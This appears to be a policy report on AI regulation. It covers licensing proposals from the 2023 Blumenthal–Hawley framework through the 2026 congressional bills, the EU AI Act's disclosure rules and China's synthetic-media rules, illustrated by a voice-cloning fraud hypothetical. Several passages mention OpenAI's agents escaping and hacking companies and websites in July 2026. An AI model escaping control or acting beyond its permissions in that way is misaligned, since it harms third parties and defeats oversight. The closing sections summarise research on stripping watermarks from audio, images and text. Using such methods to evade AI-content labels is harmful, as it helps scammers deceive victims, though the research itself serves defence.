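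| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | Risk management and user protection | In force |

California's threshold will be slow to change. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, a state agency will recommend changes to the legislature each year. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

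CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 puts duties only on developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so the state has to rely heavily on a developer's own count of its operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Without an outside check, a company close to the threshold could also choose a counting method that keeps it below.

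It is not certain when the first model crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Korean officials said in September 2025 that no model anywhere had reached it, but David Sacks, the critic of Amodei's plan, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ in November 2026. If compute had grown fourfold a year in between, the leading models would have used about 2 × 10²⁶ when the Korean officials made their statement. Developers seldom publish the figures, so either claim could be wrong.

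Sacks was objecting to a proposed American cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said that it could burden smaller developers and so favour the richest labs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of that size would cost only $7 million, and chips have become cheaper since, so many companies could now cross the cutoff. The burden on them would depend on what the law required. A short report would be a small burden, but a long wait for approval could ruin a start-up. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A federal law could do the same, though a small company that had trained a very capable model would then face lighter duties.

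## The Blumenthal–Hawley plan to license AI developers

In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic and Republican leaders of a Senate subcommittee, published a plan to license AI developers. Under a licensing system, developers would need permission before training or selling their most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended licensing to the subcommittee on 16 May. President Biden's order, issued five months after Altman's recommendation, required developers only to report on those models. Congress did not adopt the plan, but parts of it have returned in the bills of 2026.

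### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording that sounded like him. He had asked ChatGPT how he would begin, and voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches read out the answer. He said people might find this funny, but he had wondered what would have happened if the program had endorsed Ukraine's surrender (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He then asked for safety tests, disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers, limits on the most dangerous uses, and liability for harm, but didn't mention licences.

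In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. His written testimony, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, was more tentative and offered registration as an alternative. When Senator John Kennedy later asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, along with safety standards and independent audits. He thought training compute would be the easiest way to set the threshold, but he preferred to define it by what a model could do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent.

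Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, testified that independent scientists should examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her approach, a bank that used a chatbot to reject loan applicants would have legal duties, but the company that trained the chatbot might not.

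Hawley was wary of a new agency because he thought agencies usually come to serve the industries they regulate. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead, and *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023) lists company liability among his main concerns. The plan he published with Blumenthal four months after the hearing combined the licensing Altman had proposed with the right to sue that Hawley wanted.

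Altman's proposal to license only the most capable models would not have covered the software that copied Blumenthal's voice for his demonstration.

### What the senators proposed

Blumenthal called the 8 September framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework was a short list of principles in five parts, without the definitions and deadlines of a bill.

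The plan would require a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, or models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after its data properly and report harmful incidents. An independent oversight body would run the system. It could audit applicants, as Crowell's *Oversight of AI* explains, and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, which may have been a condition of Hawley's support.

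The senators did not say on what grounds the body would refuse a licence. In their section on licensing, they wrote that companies should "register", which often means only filing information. They also did not say whether a company needed its licence before training a model or only before releasing it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that proper licensing would first require defining its key elements.

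The second category could have mattered a great deal for fraud. Facial recognition is high-risk partly because it uses a person's biometric features, and voice cloning copies a biometric feature. If the oversight body had treated cloning services as high-risk, it could have required them to check for the speaker's consent as a condition of the licence. The company that cloned Daniel's voice would then have known exactly what it had to do, whereas the FTC's proposed "reason to know" standard did not specify what suppliers had to do.

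**Liability.** The oversight body and private citizens could sue AI companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other "cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court recognises. Crowell expected that this could lead to a spate of lawsuits. The right to sue might have helped Ruth, but the framework didn't require courts to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that protects online services from suits over other people's content, does not apply to AI. They wanted Congress to directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-made child sexual abuse material and election interference. They did not include fraud, presumably because it was already illegal.

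The senators wanted export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Models are harder to contain, because publishing a model's parameters online makes them available in every country. The framework didn't say whether American companies could still publish parameters. Interpreted strictly, the export controls might have restricted open models more than the licences would.

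The plan would require developers to publish plain-language information about a model's training data, accuracy and limits. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and companies would have to watermark deepfakes. Anyone could look up serious incidents in a public database. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer a human review. The senators also wanted strict limits on generative AI for children.

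Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley do not appear to have introduced a licensing bill then or since.

### The bill on Section 230

The senators did introduce a bill on one part of the plan, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, on 14 June 2023. It would have removed Section 230's protection for online services against civil claims and state prosecutions if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". The bill defined generative AI as a system that can produce new text, images, audio or other media from a person's prompts.

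If the bill had passed, the cloning service would have had no immunity, so Ruth's lawyers would not have had to argue about whether the service or its customer created the deceptive message. But the bill only removed a defence. Ruth would still have needed a claim under some other law.

The word "involves" made the bill very broad. Suppose a social network offers an AI tool that corrects grammar, and a user runs a libellous post through it. The user invented the libel, but the victim could argue that the network has lost its immunity because the claim involves its use of generative AI. A narrower bill could have removed immunity only for what the AI contributed, but the broad version would have spared courts from working out which words came from the user and which from the model.

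In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

### Two fuller designs

Blumenthal and Hawley could have borrowed detail from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper covers only highly capable general models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and argues that such models are hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities spread quickly when somebody steals, copies or publishes the model.

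In a 2023 paper, Anderljung and his co-authors proposed that experts and governments write safety standards, that developers register with a regulator and report to it, and that the government enforce the standards. Under the initial standards, developers would assess a model's dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine it, restrict its release according to its risks, and monitor it after release. The paper suggested 10²⁶ operations in training as a possible cutoff for regulation, the same figure Biden's executive order used that October.

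They presented licensing as one way to enforce these rules, alongside supervision and fines, and thought it suitable only for the most dangerous activities. Governments could license either the development of a model or its release. Licensing release is more familiar and interferes less with research. But a thief can steal an unreleased model, and a company can misuse one internally, so the danger may begin before release. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has made the case for licensing development much stronger.

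In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in an open letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They wanted a tiered federal licensing system, with requirements that grew with the harm an AI system could do. They also wanted licensing to address present harms, which the pause letter's critics had accused the institute of neglecting, as well as future dangers.

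The tiered system could in principle cover a voice-cloning company, which the Anderljung proposal would leave out. But someone would have to decide which tier each product belongs in. A cloning service would be in the bottom tier if tiers depend on computing power, but much higher if they depend on likely harm to individuals. General chatbots might also rank high on likely harm, because people can use them for nearly anything. A regulator might then put most popular products in a demanding tier or argue with each company about what its customers will do.

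The two designs also need different regulators. Anderljung's regulator would deal with a few companies and could examine each closely. A tiered system's regulator might have thousands of applicants and would probably have to rely on standard forms for most of them.

### Justification before release

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two law professors, made the fullest legal case for licences in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 journal article that expanded on their 2022 argument. They thought regulators had relied too much on acting after harm, when victims often had no remedy. Under their proposal, a high-risk system would be unlawful until its developer showed that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

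They distinguished justification from transparency. A company that publishes how its hiring software works is being transparent, even if the software favours men. Under a duty to justify, the company would have to show that the software was fair enough to use before selling it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which frankly lists the model's flaws, would not have met that duty.

Their test suits products with a specific purpose. A regulator can ask how often a facial recognition system picks the wrong person, and whether it does so more often for some groups. It is much harder to decide what evidence would show that a general chatbot is "appropriate", since nobody knows all its uses. Malgieri and Pasquale could reply that the seller should bear the burden of this uncertainty, because the seller profits from the product. That seems reasonable for software that decides who gets a job but less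 convincing for software that suggests recipes, and the same model may do both.

A licensing rule would require a company to get approval before selling its product, whereas ordinary consumer protection law leaves the regulator to act first. Under Section 5, a company may sell its product until the FTC has gathered evidence and persuaded a judge, or its own commissioners, that the company has broken the law. OpenAI could therefore go on selling GPT-4 while the FTC left CAIDP's complaint undecided. If OpenAI had needed a licence, the same delay would have kept the model off the market.

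The burden of proof depends on when the regulator acts. The FTC has to prove a violation, whereas a licence applicant has to show that its product is safe enough. The applicant also has most of the relevant documents, while the FTC must demand them. A licensing body can refuse a product, attach conditions to it or withdraw permission later, but the FTC can seek orders, refunds and sometimes penalties. Licensing might have prevented the call to Ruth, but once she had paid, suspending the cloning company's licence would not have returned her $9,000.

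Consumer law sometimes acts too late to prevent harm, and the victims are easy to identify. A licensing body may hold back a useful product, such as a voice-cloning service for people who are losing their speech, and the people it would have helped may never know. Licensing officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad product than delaying a good one. Their caution may be justified when a failure could be catastrophic, but it is harder to defend for products whose worst failures a court can remedy with money.

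### Would licences protect the largest companies?

When a leading company calls for licensing, people naturally suspect that it wants to keep competitors out. At a hearing four days after the framework came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing advanced models. Altman had told senators that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though he would not be writing those rules himself.

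The suspicion is only partly justified for frontier models. A training run above 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $70 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used, so even a $2 million application would add less than 3%, though a long wait could still hurt a young company. The framework's other category is a bigger worry, because a start-up that sells facial recognition may have only a handful of employees and may not have millions to spare. A costly licence could easily leave the market to its largest rivals.

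Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, raised a more fundamental objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, his July 2023 response to Anderljung and his co-authors. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses, and argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general model before release, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee what people will do with pens, paper or computers. Ferguson later used a similar comparison to argue against the FTC's case over Rytr.

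Howard also thought strict licences would end open models at the frontier. Developers of an open model publish its parameters, so anyone can run it, study it and train it further. The developers can't monitor its users or withdraw it later, so they could hardly satisfy a regulator that required both. Only employees of a few companies, and governments able to pressure those companies, would then have full access to the strongest models, while everyone else used restricted versions. Howard considered this concentration of power more dangerous than wide access.

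Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week. In June, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that criminals could use the model for fraud, spam and malware, and asked how the company had assessed the risk.

Howard and the Anderljung group agree that nobody can take back a published model. They disagree about whether it is more dangerous to give the public the model or to leave it with a few institutions that face no competition. The answer probably depends on what the model can do. Outsiders can test an open chatbot for bias or use it to run a private service, and a scammer gains little from it that he couldn't get elsewhere. But if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, one bad user could cause a disaster, and Howard's preferred remedy of punishing misuse would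 come too late. Howard's argument is therefore a good reason to set a high threshold for licensing, but it doesn't show that no model should need a license.

### Box-ticking, liability and expertise

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, objected for the opposite reason. It feared that licensing would become a formality and that companies would use their licences to avoid responsibility. If a model harmed someone, the company could say that the government had examined and approved it.

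American law on medical products shows that this can happen. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue under state law over the catheter's safety, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a woman who had lost an arm sue a drug company over its warnings, even though the FDA had approved the label. The rulings differed largely because Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs.

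Congress could therefore address AI Now's objection by stating in the law that a licence is no defence to a lawsuit. The framework suggested this approach by keeping private suits alongside the licences, but it didn't specify how much weight a court should give the regulator's approval. Even without a formal defence, a jury might be less willing to find a company negligent if it had passed every official test.

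The usefulness of the tests would depend on who carried them out, because a company can choose which results to show an examiner who doesn't know what else to ask for. At the May hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em." Stanford University's 2023 AI Index found that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went to work for governments.

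The government could charge applicants fees to pay for expert staff. Companies' fees already cover nearly half of the FDA's budget. But the agency would then depend on money from the companies it was examining, which was Hawley's original worry about agencies. Fees also wouldn't give the agency a reliable way to test for safety. The FDA can ask for a trial comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not. In 2023 no comparable test could show that a frontier model was safe, so an honest regulator would have had to refuse every application or approve models on weak evidence.

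The lack of good tests is a problem for other forms of regulation too. An FTC lawyer trying to prove that a model is likely to injure people needs the same kind of evidence. But it is a bigger problem for licensing, because officials have to decide by a deadline.

### From licences to evaluations

In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley moved towards testing with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information about their models before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Unlike licence applicants, they would not have to pass the tests. Officials would report their findings and recommend longer-term rules to Congress.

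A year later the senators were pressing for a vote on the bill, Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote that AI agents hacking into public websites had removed any lingering doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender also reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, ruled out action before the election and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump, according to the same article, called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

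The groups behind the tiered plan had also changed their position. On 16 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) signed a letter to senators with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They didn't explicitly ask for licences. But a government that can set a binding standard and stop a model that fails it has most of a licensing body's power, so the groups may have changed their wording more than their aim.

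Senate negotiators were already working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started from a proposal friendlier to the industry. Their June 2026 draft would have suspended state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

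On 23 July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size. Under the thresholds given in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish reports on it and tell the government about incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for an annual independent audit. A higher tier covered "very large" developers.

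These tiers are based on a company's resources, whereas those in the 2023 letter were based on the harm a system could do. Using resources largely answers the complaint about burdening small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who said the act would let smaller innovators spend their time building technology. But like California's revenue threshold, the tiers can miss the occasional small company that makes something very dangerous.

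The July bill contained no licence. It included an emergency power, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls "a big stick", and narrowed the override of state law to three functions. Trahan has since revised the bill again. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version does not override any stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

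### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

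| Proposal | What it keeps from the 2023 framework | What it drops or changes |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluation of advanced models | No licence and no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A licence, with approval needed before release | Independent organisations verify the models, where the framework had the oversight body audit companies |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government examination, and liability for some harms | A power to block models replaces the general licence; adds limits on how fast capabilities grow |

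MONITOR is the closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. Under it, a developer can't release its model if the regulator doesn't act on its application, whereas under a power to block, the developer can sell the model unless officials stop it. This difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. A licence required only for release would not cover that internal use. The evaluators would also see more than an outside auditor who depends on what a company hands over, though the government would have to find skilled enough people. MONITOR and FRONTIER reduce that problem by relying on private verifiers, but a verifier that wants more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient.

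The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. The center could, in effect, forbid fully automated AI research. None of the 2023 licensing plans went that far, but the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence would go further.

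Its liability rule covers unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. The rule would apply to the companies OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026, but not to Ruth's case, because the cloning model did what the caller told it to do.

The 2026 proposals all deal with frontier models and leave out the other half of the framework, the licence for "high-risk situations", which might have covered voice cloning. They also drop the independent oversight body. A regulator inside the Commerce Department answers to a member of the president's cabinet, and a president who calls the danger a hoax may see little reason to block anything. But Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A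 law would make it harder for this administration or the next to abandon such checks quietly.

Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law and promised civil penalties and emergency powers, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in July 2027, companies would not face the main requirements until January 2029.

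Even that date is optimistic, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control it, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto what passes. The SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor so far is Maloy. She wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which fairly summarizes what Malgieri and Pasquale meant by justification.

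## The EU AI Act and China's rules on synthetic media

The European Union and China now require companies to mark AI-made voices and videos, which the U.S. Congress has never done. China's first rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023. The EU spent that year negotiating its AI Act, a much broader law whose marking requirements began to apply only in August 2026.

### The AI Act as negotiated in 2023

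The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers by the risk of their use.

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them | A ban |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
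| Transparency risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

Voice cloning normally falls in the third tier. The Act treats software that assesses borrowers as high-risk but exempts software that detects financial fraud. Without that exemption, banks using fraud-detection software might have faced stricter rules than companies supplying voice-cloning software.

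A general chatbot did not fit this scheme, because it has no single use. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version that put duties on the developers of foundation models such as GPT-4. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with help from independent experts, check their training data and register each model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

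France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in November they proposed that developers instead follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They worried about holding back European companies such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

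The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that level. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally dangerous. The threshold therefore works roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended, by identifying models for closer scrutiny, and developers of models above it do not need a licence.

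### Disclosure under Article 50

The disclosure duties in Article 52 of the draft are now in Article 50. The current text (European Commission, *Article 50*) distinguishes providers, who make AI systems, from deployers, who use them.

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made |
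| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that providers must mark. They exempt some synthetic voices that help disabled people communicate.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel live in Milan and the call comes in December 2026. If the cloning company sells to customers in the EU, it must mark the audio, wherever its offices are. A company that has never offered its service there might not have to, because under the guidelines an unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU does not by itself make the duty apply to a foreign provider.

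The Act also requires the caller to disclose a deepfake, unless he is using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so a full-time scammer must tell Ruth that Daniel's voice is a deepfake, though he is not going to comply.

If he speaks live through a voice converter, the company that made the converter could not rely on the exception for live content that nobody records. That exception applies only where marking is technically infeasible and the audience knows that the content is artificial, and Ruth does not know that it is.

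The EU AI Act has lighter rules for scam emails and texts. Deployers must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which excludes private messages. The chatbot's provider must still mark the text so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

Article 50 places no duty on companies that only carry other people's content, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marks. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and prominent labels on deceptive media are one measure they may use. That act would not require Ruth's phone company to check calls for a watermark.

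### Which EU law could return Ruth's money?

The AI Act gives Ruth a right to complain to a regulator, but she would have to rely on older laws to seek a refund.

| Law | Whom it might catch | Use to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A business that misleads consumers, including a cloning company that exaggerates its safeguards | Little, because she was not the cloning company's customer |
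| GDPR | Whoever copied Daniel's voice without a legal ground | Mainly gives Daniel a claim |
| Payment Services Directive | Her bank, if it refuses to refund an unauthorised payment | A refund if the caller got into her account, but generally not if she pressed "send" |

The payments directive of 2015 makes much the same distinction as American law. In November 2025 negotiators agreed on a replacement that will make banks refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank. It still does not cover customers deceived by a caller posing as a grandson, and the transition period runs beyond 2026.

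Another recent change could help Ruth more. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check before a transfer whether the name the customer enters matches the receiving account. If Ruth enters the lawyer's name and the account belongs to a stranger, her bank must warn her. The check works just as well against a human mimic, because it does not depend on the voice. It fails if the caller gives her the account holder's real name and a plausible reason for using it, such as that the money has to go through a court clerk.

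The EU has also rewritten its strict-liability law to cover software sold from 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money they sent to a scammer.

### China's deep synthesis provisions

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese government's term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its provisions on deep synthesis with two ministries, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They have four main requirements:

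- A service that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person they are imitating and get that person's separate consent.
- It must verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone or identity-card number, before letting them publish anything.
- It must add a technical mark to its output, and a conspicuous label where a cloned voice or altered face might confuse the public. Nobody may remove these.
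- It must review what users enter and what the system produces, keep logs, and have procedures against telephone and online fraud.

The consent rule requires a company to prompt its user to ask Daniel for consent, but not to confirm that he gave it. A tick-box like those Consumer Reports found on American sites might satisfy the rule.

China's identity checks would probably do more against fraud. If police traced a recording to a particular service, they could find out who made it, unless the scammer had bought someone else's account. But the provisions also forbid using deep synthesis to harm the national image, so police could just as easily trace a satirist who cloned an official's voice, whom few other countries would call a criminal.

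The rules did not prevent a widely reported fraud that April. According to the police in Baotou, a city in northern China, a businessman surnamed Guo received a video call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend. The caller asked to pass a deposit through Guo's company account, and within ten minutes Guo had sent 4.3 million yuan, then about $620,000. He discovered the fraud when he contacted the real friend. The police and the bank froze about 3.4 million yuan of the money.

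The provisions had been in force for three months and did not prevent the call, though one case cannot show how many others they stopped. The bank and the police saved most of Guo's money by acting quickly, and they could have done the same if the caller had used a physical disguise instead of AI.

### The generative AI measures and the labelling rules of 2025

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. The draft published in April would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version sets a more achievable standard and requires them to take effective steps to improve the data's quality.

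Two of the duties are relevant to fraud. A company that finds a user breaking the law with its service must warn, restrict or suspend that user, keep records and report the matter. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this second requirement worked like a licence for public chatbots, and Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to everyone only at the end of August, after the government approved it. Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing plan about a week later. The Chinese assessment, however, mostly covers political content.

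More detailed labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025. Companies must add a noticeable label and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a recording or picture. For audio, the noticeable label can be a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

Unlike Article 50, these rules also bind platforms. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If it finds no label but the uploader declares that AI was used, it must label the content as possibly AI-made. If it only detects traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-made.

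Someone like Ruth's caller could use a loophole. A user can ask for a file without the noticeable label if he accepts responsibility for labelling it himself. The hidden label remains, but it is in the file's metadata, not the sound, so it would not reach Ruth over the phone. The company must keep a record in these cases for at least six months, which would help the police later.

In June 2025, before the labelling rules took effect, the regulator reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. These are the regulator's own figures for its enforcement work across many kinds of violation, and they do not show whether fraud fell.

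### Can a label stop a scam?

A mark identifying the voice as AI-generated can warn Ruth in time only if the caller's tool adds it, it survives editing and the phone line, and someone checks for it before she pays. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives the chance of a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of scammers used tools that add marks, half the marks survived, and a third of calls went through a network that checked. One scam call in ten would then set off a warning. The one-third figure is generous, because neither the EU nor China requires phone companies to check.

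Popular AI tools are increasingly marking the content they generate. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary EU code on how to mark and label AI content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI, one of the signatories, now marks audio as well as images, according to 高's article for a Chinese business news service, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text.

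A scammer can avoid all of these by running an open model on his own computer. Article 50 does apply to finished open-source systems, but not to bare models and other components that people assemble themselves. Even where an open tool adds a watermark, the user may be able to switch it off. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion added the watermark in a separate step, which anyone could disable by deleting a line of code.

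### How well do watermarks survive?

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it is harder to lose than metadata. The most thorough test for audio is probably *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), by Yizhu Wen and colleagues. They tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of removal attack in 109 configurations, from ordinary signal processing to alteration by other AI models, and found that no scheme withstood all of them.

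Özer and colleagues tested four schemes the same year in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*. AI-based compression, which reduces speech to a compact code and then regenerates it, did the most damage, even to schemes trained to withstand it. This makes sense because compressors keep what listeners can hear, and watermarks are designed to be inaudible. Some of these compressors are free, so a scammer can destroy a watermark without understanding how it works.

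Image watermarks have a similar weakness. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues added noise to marked pictures and had an AI model reconstruct them. This removed 93–99% of the marks made by a scheme called RivaGAN, whereas older attacks had removed at most 3%. Some newer schemes build the mark into the structure of the picture. Kassis and Hengartner attacked these in *UnMarker* (2025) and cut the best detection rate to 43%.

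A chatbot can also watermark text by slightly favouring some words over others, but the pattern is only detectable in a long passage. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, with false alarms held to one in 100,000. A scam message is often far shorter than that, and one claiming to be from a grandson in hospital might be 30 words long.

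Under the guidelines, marks should resist deliberate attacks as well as ordinary editing, but the Act requires this only "as far as this is technically feasible". A company can therefore comply fully even if a determined scammer knows how to remove its mark. The best argument for requiring a mark on every cheap cloning website is that most scammers are probably not that determined, and some will not realise the mark is there.

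Marks on AI-made media also help only if someone checks for them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video, with its provenance record intact, to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description. Requiring platforms to check, as China does, would deal with this part of the problem. It might help most against investment fraud, because fake celebrity advertisements stay on a platform where software can examine them.

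The EU guidelines leave people to decide when to check. Providers must give the public a way to detect their marks, and the European Commission says people should get the result when they decide to verify something. Ruth will not decide to verify a voice she recognises, but a journalist, a bank's fraud team or the police might check a suspicious recording.

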